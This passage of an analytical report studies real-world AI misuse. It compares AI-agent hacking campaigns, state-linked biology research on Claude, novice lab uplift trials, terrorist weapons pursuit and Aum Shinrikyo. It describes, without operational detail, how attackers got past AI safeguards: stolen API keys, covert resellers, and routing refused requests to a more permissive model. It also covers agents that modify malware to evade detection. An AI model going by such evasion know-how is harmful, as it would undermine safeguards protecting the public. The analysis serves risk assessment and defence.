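Anthropic's September 2026 report contains enough detail to compare two kinds of attacker. One is the Russian espionage group behind the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, which Anthropic links to the group known publicly as Midnight Blizzard. The other is a loose set of criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. The table compares them using Anthropic's measures of speed, scale and depth (how far the attackers got and what they took).

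| | Russian espionage group | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Agents rebuilt the group's malware whenever security software detected it | About three hours from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems |
| Scale | More than 20 organisations targeted | Data taken from about 200 customers of one supplier and thousands of customers of another |
| Depth | Email from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority | More than a terabyte from one company, including millions of payment card records, and access to tens of millions of airline passenger records |
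| Decisions that people kept | Each choice of target, and changes to the agents' instructions | General goals, and how to make money from the data |

The espionage group gained speed mainly by getting past defenses faster. A new detection rule used to force attackers to spend time changing their tools, but this group's AI agents monitored the security software and modified the malware until it was no longer detected. The group also ran some jobs on a schedule with no human involvement, including renewing stolen access and copying files from victims' online storage.

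The criminals gave their agents more freedom. An operator might tell an agent to use a credential or collect data from a set of targets, then leave it to work out what each system contained. Anthropic observes that the operators often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. After breaking into one software supplier, they took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of that work.

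The criminals had far more victims than the espionage group. But the espionage group stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and took over messaging accounts, targeting at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials. A severity scale based on the number of records stolen would rank these thefts near the bottom, even though a drone design could matter a great deal in a war.

The comparison can't show what caused the difference in scale. Both groups used agents and reached some victims through suppliers, so neither factor distinguishes them. The groups also had different aims, since spies pick victims for the information those victims hold, while extortionists can profit from almost anyone's data.

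Comparisons are more informative when the AI is the same and something else differs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a propaganda case in which some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. The use of AI could not explain the difference, and OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably did. None of the cyber cases allows as clean a comparison, which limits what we can conclude from them about the four factors below.

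### Agents that carry out the work

The cases are good evidence that agents make attacks faster and let one person run more of them. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At four hours of AI work for every ten minutes of human review, one person could in principle oversee 24 tasks at once, though checking for false results would reduce that number. Claude also sustained several operations per second, which no human could do by hand.

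Later cases support the same conclusion. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider in which attackers planted hidden access tools on three servers within 13 minutes. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, Forlini (2026) writes that hackers are becoming "AI agent babysitters".

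Agents can also make attacks so cheap that even a low success rate can be profitable. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) reports that agents attacked more than 1,200 websites and breached over 100 companies, with some of the successful intrusions costing about $50. This is one of the few cases where the number of attempted attacks is reported as well as the number of successes. If each company had one website, the figures imply that roughly one attempt in 12 succeeded.

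Agents increase the speed and volume of attacks, but the cases don't establish whether they make an individual attack more severe, because there are examples on both sides. Anthropic warns that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", and says that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises in its report.

An analyst could test whether the use of agents is linked to severity by adding losses or victim counts to the cases in *AI Hacking Incidents*, then comparing attacks that agents carried out with attacks in which AI only assisted a person. The comparison should stay within one year, because agents were rare before 2026 and much else has changed since. A comparison for 2026 would include 79 cases in which AI did attack work and 98 in which it didn't.

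Even then, unequal detection could make agents look less dangerous than they are. If agents leave conspicuous traces, as Google found, investigators may stop some of their attacks early, while quieter attacks by people may appear in the record only when the damage was too large to miss.

### Stolen and resold access to models

Attackers increasingly use AI accounts that belong to someone else. A French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Google reports that groups linked to China used tools to pool accounts from several AI companies, and tried to register premium accounts automatically and cancel them immediately.

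Stolen access could worsen an attack in several ways. The attacker uses the AI for free, and the traffic appears to come from the key's legitimate owner, which could delay detection. The hacktivist's software mixed malicious requests with the owner's normal ones for this reason. If a company bans one account, the attacker may also already be using another.

Stolen access could therefore plausibly lead to a longer campaign. The cases illustrate this link but don't prove it, because nobody knows what the attackers would have done without the keys. The hacktivist might have paid for an account or used a model that anyone can download. The criminals who stole keys were already skilled at stealing credentials, so their skill could explain both the stolen access and the damage.

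AI companies could use data they already have to compare how long attackers with stolen keys and similarly skilled attackers with ordinary accounts operated before discovery. They could also examine what happened after a key's owner cancelled it. Access would be an important constraint if attacks usually stopped for weeks, but much less important if they resumed within an hour on another model.

Coders need to be careful with resold access. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it advertised as cheap Claude access, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic credentials. A buyer who confessed to hacking "with Claude" could therefore be mistaken. Anthropic's account of the Russian espionage group doesn't mention stolen access, so a coder should enter whether the group used it as unknown.

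A Russian-speaking criminal tried to reach an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude by attacking about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, but never reached it. The case shows that attackers want access to stronger models, but it can't show how much more harm such a model would have enabled.

### Suppliers with many customers

A break-in at a supplier can expose all of its customers. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates obtained data from about 200 organisations through one software provider and from thousands through another. The hacktivist's campaign reached at least 14 of its 42 targets. At that success rate, an attacker would need about 600 attempts to enter 200 organisations one by one.

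This is the best-supported of the four causes, if severity means the number of organisations affected. The mechanism is simple and would work for an attacker who had never used AI. The 2020 SolarWinds attack, one of those whose cost Google's experts estimated, was also a supplier breach. The supplier had its customers before the attack, so their number can't be a result of the attacker's success.

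However, if analysts measure severity by the number of organisations affected, this factor increases severity by definition. The finding is more informative if they measure the loss to each customer. Some of the 200 organisations may have lost trivial data, and a direct attack on a single hospital could do more harm than all 200 losses combined.

If a supplier contained a breach within an hour, the breach would be unlikely to appear among Anthropic's cases. An analyst would need a list of all known breaches at suppliers of similar size, including the contained ones, to find out how often the harm spreads and what stops it.

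It is also unclear how much AI adds. Criminals could always break into a supplier, but sorting through hundreds of customers' unfamiliar systems took skilled labour. Agents may have removed that limit, as the 34-hour theft of login tokens suggests. An analyst could test this by comparing the share of exposed customers whose data attackers stole in breaches before and after agents became common. If the share rose sharply, the combination of agents and a supplier breach would be more dangerous than either alone.

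AI companies' suppliers also belong in this category. In March 2026 a criminal group claimed to have compromised several widely used software packages, including LiteLLM, which connects applications to different AI models. Google warns that the breach could have exposed many organisations' AI keys. A supplier breach may therefore lead to more stolen access, so an analyst who treats the two as independent could count the same breach twice.

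### The attacker's own skill

Anthropic argues that unsophisticated attackers can now carry out sophisticated attacks. In its most striking example, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone broke into political and media organisations, took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a search engine for looking up supporters of a political movement by name. Anthropic believes a campaign like this would have needed a team a year earlier.

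The case is good evidence that AI can replace labour, since one person did the work of many. It is weaker evidence that AI can replace skill, because Anthropic doesn't report what the hacktivist could do before using AI. Someone who designs a custom tool and manages several agents may already have been a capable programmer.

Other cases have the same problem. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates, and the group's agents found more than a dozen possible zero-day vulnerabilities in one month. But one of the students had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The malware developer in OpenAI's case mixed simple requests with ones that required deep knowledge of Windows. The criminal who tried to reach the unreleased Claude model had a history of attacking hotel booking and financial companies.

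Operators' mistakes are a better clue. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate ran an operation that searched 1.8 million mobile apps for exposed credentials but left details of its own systems exposed. This suggests that AI can make an operation larger without making its operator competent at everything, although a careless expert could make the same mistakes.

So far, the cases show only that attackers with little skill can carry out serious attacks. They don't establish whether more skilled attackers tend to cause more severe harm, because they include few attackers who failed. If 1,000 beginners asked a model to help them hack a company and three succeeded, a report on only those three would make skill look irrelevant because it would leave out the 997 who failed.

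To test whether AI replaces skill or multiplies it, an AI company could sample accounts that attempted intrusions, estimate each user's skill from their earliest requests, and record how far they got. A controlled trial would give stronger evidence. Researchers could recruit beginners and experts, randomly give AI to half of each group, and have everyone attack the same practice network. If AI helped the beginners much more, it would be replacing skill. If it helped the experts more, skill would still matter and AI would be multiplying it.

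### More software flaws, the same share exploited

The number of newly disclosed software flaws provides a partial check that doesn't depend on published AI cases. Security researchers record these flaws in the public CVE catalogue. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in November that the year's total had passed 100,000. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November and that another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

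The number of recorded flaws is by itself a poor measure of danger. Most of these flaws existed before anyone found them, and finding one lets the software's maker fix it. According to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws found by AI. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

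But if attackers exploited 1.4% of recorded flaws in both years, the number exploited would have risen from about 670 of those recorded in 2025 to about 1,370 of those recorded by mid-November 2026. Google also found growth, though it counts far fewer exploited flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, a story for The Record, reports 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, a 67% increase in the monthly rate. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100%.

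The steady share fits two explanations. Attackers may have been short of flaws to exploit, in which case a larger supply would lead to more attacks. Or they may have been short of labour, in which case the share should have halved as the number of flaws doubled, unless AI also doubled the work attackers could do. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations, so they neither confirm nor rule out that agents caused the increase.

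Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws, many of them already public and patched, rather than to a surge in zero-days. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust. Attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to study patches and work out which flaws they fix. That would fit the evidence that agents increase speed, and would mean that defenders who install patches slowly are more exposed than before.

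These figures count flaws, not victims. A flaw that attackers use against 10,000 companies adds one to the total, the same as a flaw they use against a single company. The vulnerability data therefore help check the pace of hacking, but they can't show whether the worst attacks are getting worse.

### How far the worst case falls short

On the reported figures, none of Anthropic's cyber cases comes close to California's threshold for catastrophe, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic describes no deaths or injuries. The largest sum it mentions is the $1.5 million to $2.5 million that one criminal hoped to get by selling stolen data or using it for extortion. California's financial threshold is at least 400 times larger than that sum, and OpenAI's, which starts in the hundreds of billions of dollars, is at least 40,000 times larger.

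The true gap is probably smaller, because a ransom demand doesn't measure the victim's loss. Anthropic gives no total losses for these cases. The supplier breaches could have cost much more than any ransom. If 2,000 customers of one supplier each lost $500,000, the total would be $1 billion. Attackers have already reached that many organisations, but there is no evidence that the average loss was close to $500,000.

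The attackers' aims explain much of the shortfall. The criminals wanted data that they could sell or use for extortion, and the spies wanted to keep watching. Both could succeed while their victims' systems kept running. By contrast, the 13 attacks that Google's experts costed include WannaCry and NotPetya, which disrupted organisations' computers on a large scale in 2017, and a 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. These attacks happened without modern AI agents, so the absence of similar attacks from Anthropic's cases doesn't mean that attackers who use AI can't cause destruction.

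Criminals may also find many modest attacks more profitable than one enormous one. Anthropic argues that AI agents reduce the cost of an attack but leave the potential reward largely unchanged. A criminal who can break into a company for $50 has reason to attack companies that were previously not worth the trouble, which would raise total losses without making any single incident larger.

Safeguards may have helped too, since none of these cases involved Anthropic's most capable models. If criminals obtained an equally capable model without safeguards, the gap between past cases and the threshold could become a poor predictor of future harm.

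These cases came closest to physical disruption at an energy company, where the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could remotely control the current in electric car chargers at customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as their claim and does not report that they tried it.

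## What the biological cases show

A biological attack could do far more harm than any of these hacking campaigns, but there is much less evidence about how people misuse AI in biology. Most of the public evidence from real use comes from five cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before. Anthropic reports no attack, accident or injury in any of the five cases.

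### Five research projects

The users were working scientists or people who supplied scientists with access to Claude. All of them got around Anthropic's limits on which countries may use its models.

| Research | Who the users were | What Claude contributed | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more harmful | Customers of a covert access platform, with work planned at a military institute | Later, help with editing research outputs | Blocked the original grant application |
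| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher at a credible institution | Data analysis, study planning and editing | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | One customer of an account reseller, applying for a state-associated laboratory | A complete draft of a grant application | Didn't block it |
| Animal venoms as a source of medicines | A researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of toxins and software to optimise them | Mostly didn't interfere |
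| Redesigning toxins by computer | A researcher in a national programme | Design work and progress reports | Mostly didn't interfere |

The chikungunya project was gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The virus causes fever and severe pain that can last for months, and no licensed treatment exists. Anthropic's filter blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped edit material from the same research after the platform's operator regained access. Anthropic inferred from this material that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

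Bird flu has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but it doesn't yet spread efficiently between people. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a plan still in its early stages. Anthropic judged the uplift limited and mainly clerical, because the two models involved couldn't do expert-level biology.

A much stronger model, Opus 5, drafted the poxvirus application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. Its contribution is hard to judge because nobody knows how long the scientist would have needed without it. Faster grant-writing also speeds up a research programme only if a lack of funding is holding the programme back.

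Anthropic designed its filters to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so they did not block the two toxin projects, in which specialists were working on new compounds. The company had judged that its 2025 models were far from being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

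Anthropic doesn't assert that any of these scientists intended harm. Research on how a virus becomes more dangerous can help with vaccines and early warning as well as with weapons. The poxvirus project aimed to weaken the virus, and the venom project explicitly sought painkillers and antidepressants. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in an interview for Volz's New York Times story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. Klein was concerned that a military institution was doing the research.

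### The 30-day sweep

Five alarming cases are not enough to tell how much of this research is alarming. The most useful figure comes from Anthropic's 30-day sweep of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, which found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary, and some had notable potential for harmful use.

Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 35 efforts "some" refers to, so the share with potential for harm can't be calculated. It would be about 9% if "some" meant 3 and about 34% if it meant 12. Even an exact count wouldn't give the share of efforts that served a weapons programme, because potential for harm is a much weaker criterion than intent.

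Even if Anthropic had established that none of the 35 efforts served a weapons programme, weapons work could still be fairly common among similar efforts. If 8% of them served a weapons programme, a random sample of 35 would include none of those about 5% of the time (0.92^35 ≈ 0.05). The sweep is strong evidence that most of this activity is ordinary, but it is too small to rule out a dangerous minority.

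### What the cases establish

The cases are good evidence that scientists doing potentially dangerous research wanted American models, since they used resellers and covert platforms to get them. The cases also show that these scientists succeeded, so an analysis that treats access as a precondition for harm can't assume that barring a country's scientists from a service prevents them from using the model.

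The biological cases also show the institutional setting of each project. At least four of the five projects had some connection to a state, through a military institute, a state-associated laboratory or public funding. People with laboratories, colleagues and money start much closer to a dangerous result than a lone novice. Without institutional details, an analyst would have to guess at the setting from the text of the requests.

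The cases also suggest that safeguards push users towards other models. Anthropic concludes that its filters forced the bird flu researcher to use weaker models. This is plausible, but people also choose smaller models because they are cheaper. A record of refusals on a stronger model followed by a switch would be better evidence. In the chikungunya case, the covert platform's developer arranged for a competitor's more permissive model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. A safeguard at one company may therefore reduce the help a scientist gets or only change who provides it. Finding out which would require the other company's records.

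Covert access is poor evidence of intent. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide their location to use Claude at all, even for cancer research. Suppose 10% of research projects at institutions in such countries served a weapons programme, and that all of these used covert access, as did 95% of the harmless ones. Learning that a project used covert access would raise the chance that it was weapons work from 10% to only about 10.5%. The toxin researcher's instruction to keep the progress reports vague is more suspicious, but scientists doing harmless work may also want to keep unpublished state-funded research from a foreign company.

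The cases also don't show whether the research succeeded, though chat logs can sometimes reveal this. In the same report, Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had failed. Anthropic reports no comparable result from the biology projects, and there is no harm to rate for severity. A coder should record intent as unknown, so the cases don't qualify as near misses either.

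### Graver and more sceptical readings

Anthropic regards the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists routinely get around its controls to do research that could be misused, but not as evidence that an AI-assisted biological attack is imminent.

Two former US officials who reviewed the report before publication went further. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon, told Volz that the cases were examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers using AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world support for the fear that bad actors were covertly using AI to build pathogens. Weber's reading relies partly on the belief that Russia, China and North Korea still have biological weapons programmes. If they do, a military institute's research is more worrying, but that wouldn't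 show that this project belonged to such a programme, and Anthropic doesn't name the country.

Some press coverage omitted the uncertainty. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* states that researchers used the models to develop such weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, says the company blocked "five concerning chats", but Claude completed the poxvirus application and helped with both toxin projects. Gounder complains that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails exist for cases like these.

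Sceptics doubt the evidence or its importance. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an X user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic's unverifiable statements without questioning them. The complaint is partly fair, since outsiders can't examine the conversations and the evidence supports Anthropic's case for restricting advanced biology to approved users. But the company also published details that don't help that case, including the therapeutic goals and the finding that most of the 35 efforts were ordinary science.

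Another objection would apply even if every detail were accurate. *anthropic please dont ruin bio* (2026), an essay from three months before the report, argues that biology advances slowly because experiments are slow, not because scientists lack help with thinking. If so, a model that drafts a plan in an hour adds little risk, because the laboratory work would still take months or years. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI helps people in the laboratory, because these cases can't show it.

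### Which terrorist groups sought such weapons

The five cases show little about who would want to use a biological weapon. Researchers have studied that question in terrorist groups that had no AI. Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer (2012), in *Connections Can Be Toxic*, used open-source data on organisations around the world to find which characteristics went with a decision to pursue chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They statistically compared groups that sought such weapons with groups that didn't, which isn't possible with Anthropic's cases.

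Groups were more likely to pursue these weapons if they had alliances with other groups, and if they operated from authoritarian countries with fairly strong connections to the rest of the world. *New study shows alliances and not religious ideology are key*, a summary from START, the terrorism research consortium where the three worked, adds that larger groups were more likely to pursue the weapons and that inexperienced groups were less likely to use or try to use them. The researchers found no significant relationship between religious ideology and pursuit, although earlier qualitative studies had stressed religion.

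Alliances could be a cause, since allies can share knowledge, materials and contacts. They could also be a sign of ambition, if groups that want to do something spectacular seek out partners. The data came from open sources, so the pattern may exist only because intelligence agencies and journalists learned more about the plans of large, well-connected groups. Breaking up alliances would reduce the danger only if the first explanation were true.

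Few groups pursue such weapons, which limits any study of them. *Breaking taboos*, which extended this work to 140 insurgent groups active between 1998 and 2012, describes pursuit as rare. Suppose, for illustration, that half of 140 groups were religious, and that 9 of the religious groups and 5 of the others sought such weapons. The odds ratio would be (9/61) / (5/65) ≈ 1.9, so religion would nearly double the odds of pursuit. But the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 6, which includes 1, so the relationship would not be statistically significant. A study that finds no significant effect of religion therefore hasn't shown that religion has no effect.

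Wanting a weapon and getting one also appear to depend on different factors. *CBRN Activity and Attacks by Insurgent Organizations* (Asal, Rethemeyer and colleagues, 2015) combined several datasets on insurgent groups, their attacks and the countries they operated from. According to START's *New study examines factors contributing to CBRN pursuit*, the groups most likely to pursue CBRN weapons had killed many people, had many allies and were based in wealthy countries, but those factors were not necessarily associated with the ability to acquire a weapon. Researchers studying AI misuse therefore can't rely on the factors behind intent to explain capability, which AI is more likely to change.

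The 2015 data also cover only groups that had fought a government in a conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. This excludes lone scientists and small secret cells, who are among the people AI might help most.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-known case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and it fits the statistical profile badly. The sect was large, and Japan was rich and well connected to the world economy. But Japan was a democracy, and the sect had no important alliances with other terrorist groups, so an analyst who relied on average tendencies could easily have overlooked it. Bale and Ackerman note that Aum was the first non-state group to use an actual chemical warfare agent, although others had used toxic chemicals before.

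The subway attack killed at least 13 people and injured thousands, about 50 of them severely. Deaths and serious injuries together would exceed California's threshold of 50, though they fall far short of the thousands in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Aum had also killed people with sarin in Matsumoto in 1994.

Aum had unusual advantages. By common estimates its assets were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which paid for land, equipment and a purpose-built chemical plant. It recruited university-trained scientists. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted mass killing and could order followers to work towards it in secret for years. *Jihadists’ Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a comparison of al-Qaeda and Islamic State, proposes that the use of such weapons depends on leadership, materials and technical ability. Aum had strong leadership and abundant materials, but only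 some of the necessary technical ability.

Aum's biological programme shows how much the third mattered. Aum tried for years to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax, and it released material several times, but these attempts caused no known deaths. The anthrax it spread in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain. The comparison with Aum's chemical programme is unusually good because both had the same leader, money and secrecy, yet only the chemical weapons killed people. But biological weapons may have been harder to make, so the comparison can't separate the skill of Aum's biologists from the difficulty of their task.

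Organisational problems could also limit an attack. Aum prepared the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid, and the sarin was impure and poorly dispersed. With so little time, the group could have made only limited use of more knowledge.

A modern AI model might have helped Aum's scientists understand the literature, plan experiments and recognise some of their mistakes. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies pandemic risks, argues in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that typing a question and getting a synthesised answer is very different from searching for the pieces oneself and probably failing. AI would not have supplied a dangerous strain, a laboratory, laboratory skill or followers willing to kill, but Aum lacked only the strain and perhaps some of the skill. Its trained scientists could also have presented their questions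 as medical research, so filters that screen for openly stated harmful intent might have missed them.

Because the chances of meeting each condition multiply, the same help can matter far more to one actor than to another. Suppose, for illustration, that a group like Aum has a 0.9 chance of getting the materials, a 0.9 chance of holding together in secret and a 0.05 chance of solving the technical problems. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04. If AI doubles the technical chance, the group's chance of success rises by four percentage points. A loner with corresponding chances of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.05 starts at 0.0001, and the same doubling adds only a hundredth of a percentage point. AI would add as much danger through loners as through groups like Aum only if there were about 400 such loners for each group. There may be that many, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether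 to worry more about novices or organised experts.

### Putting novices in a laboratory

History can't show how much AI would have improved Aum's chances of technical success, but a controlled trial can measure a small part of that effect. For years most of the evidence came from written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the AI evaluator METR (2026). Such scores don't show whether a beginner can turn a model's answers into working experiments.

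*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. From June to August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless research virus. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

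Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had expected about 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the 6.6% success rate they found without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

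Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

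Participants who used AI more were no more successful at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching somebody handle cells may teach a beginner more than reading an explanation. Scientists often call this kind of practical skill tacit knowledge, and many regard the lack of it as the main barrier to amateurs making biological weapons.

A reanalysis published in November 2026 complicates that explanation. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly and that only 12 of them (21%) had then succeeded. The notebooks showed that 27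 people had used the wrong pieces and 4 others the wrong method. Only 29 had a workable plan, so the success rate for the lab work could have been as high as 41%.

The models had often given wrong advice. According to the reanalysis, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so a new trial might find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but nobody has yet confirmed it with novices in a laboratory. The 41% may also overstate how much a workable plan helps, because people who plan carefully may be better at laboratory work too. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 people failed.

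Some scientists at SecureBio, including Mak, think that people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a defence. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The cell culture result gives their argument some support, since more than half of the novices without AI mastered a skill that scientists usually learn from a mentor. The low completion rate for the core tasks is evidence against it, at least for beginners with eight weeks and 2025 AI models.

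AI helps much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult written problems, with up to 13 hours to solve some of them. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Laboratory work may therefore become more of a bottleneck as AI makes planning easier.

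In the newest trial, reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the AI company Reflection compared its new model with Kimi K3, which was already available, by having novices use them to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. This measures what releasing one more model adds, whereas a comparison with the internet would have measured what AI adds. The trial was small, its results weren't statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

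### Why uplift needs a comparison group

Case records don't show how many people would have succeeded without AI, and the cell culture results illustrate why this matters. In the AI group, 53 people succeeded. If an AI company had published a report on those 53, each case would have accurately described a novice who received helpful advice from a model and grew healthy cells. Readers might have credited the model with all 53 successes. But 55% of the people without AI succeeded too, so about 42 of the 53 would probably have succeeded anyway. On these figures, AI accounts for about a fifth of the successes, and even that might be due to chance. Randomisation makes the comparison fair because skilled and motivated people are equally likely to be in either group.

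Anthropic has no comparison group for its five cases. More detail about the conversations wouldn't show what the same scientists would have done without Claude.

Trials have the opposite weakness, because they leave out most of what made Aum dangerous. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and used models without the safety filters that the public would face. Participants did the tasks separately and did not have to combine them into one project. They had no reason to hide and no wish to hurt anyone. The researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that AI could enable.

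Another difference is that the trial's participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, while the users in Anthropic's cases were professionals. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial closer to the cases would give trained biologists a harmless research problem, give a randomly chosen half of them a current model, and measure how far each group gets in the laboratory.

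## Whether minor misuse and near misses have the same causes as catastrophe

Public databases contain thousands of frauds but hardly any attempts to kill large numbers of people with AI. Analysts can learn about catastrophe from the frauds only if the two have causes in common. Workplace safety researchers have argued about a similar assumption for decades, and their experience helps show which minor cases are worth studying.

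### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, reported that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers often draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich inferred that a company with fewer accidents of all kinds would have correspondingly fewer major injuries.

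*Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), which used data from more than 25,000 workplaces, separates two claims in Heinrich's theory, that minor accidents outnumber severe ones in a triangle-like ratio and that both have similar causes. The ratio can hold even if the causes differ. Suppose a factory has 329 slips and cuts over ten years, none of them serious, and one boiler explosion that kills a worker. These numbers fit Heinrich's ratio, but a non-slip floor could prevent 200 of the slips without making the boiler any safer.

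*Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) treats Heinrich's theory as a myth that the safety profession accepted without enough evidence. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Manuele also pointed out that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explanation, and that the original files no longer exist. Without those files, nobody can check the numbers. That discredits the exact ratio, but it doesn't settle whether minor and major accidents have the same causes.

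Insurance data provide a better test. *Dismantling the health and safety pyramid*, a post on a University of Waikato blog, quotes figures from Manuele on how far US accident claims fell between 1997 and 2003:

| Size of claim | Fall in claims |
|---|---|
| Under $2,000 | 37% |
| $2,000 to $10,000 | 23% |
| $10,000 to $50,000 | 11% |
| Over $50,000 | 7% |

If small and large accidents had the same causes, removing those causes should have reduced both by similar amounts. The figures suggest that they often have different causes, but don't prove it, because employers may have discouraged workers from claiming for small injuries, which are easier to hide than severe ones.

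Minor and severe incidents more plausibly share causes when they are of the same kind. A fall from a ladder can bruise one worker and kill another, and the difference may be luck. Similarly, a $13,000 voice-cloning scam could reveal a lot about a $30 million one, but it is much less likely to reveal how someone would carry out a biological attack.

### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion. Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told a senior executive that its injury rate was its "best ever", according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety Board's official investigation.

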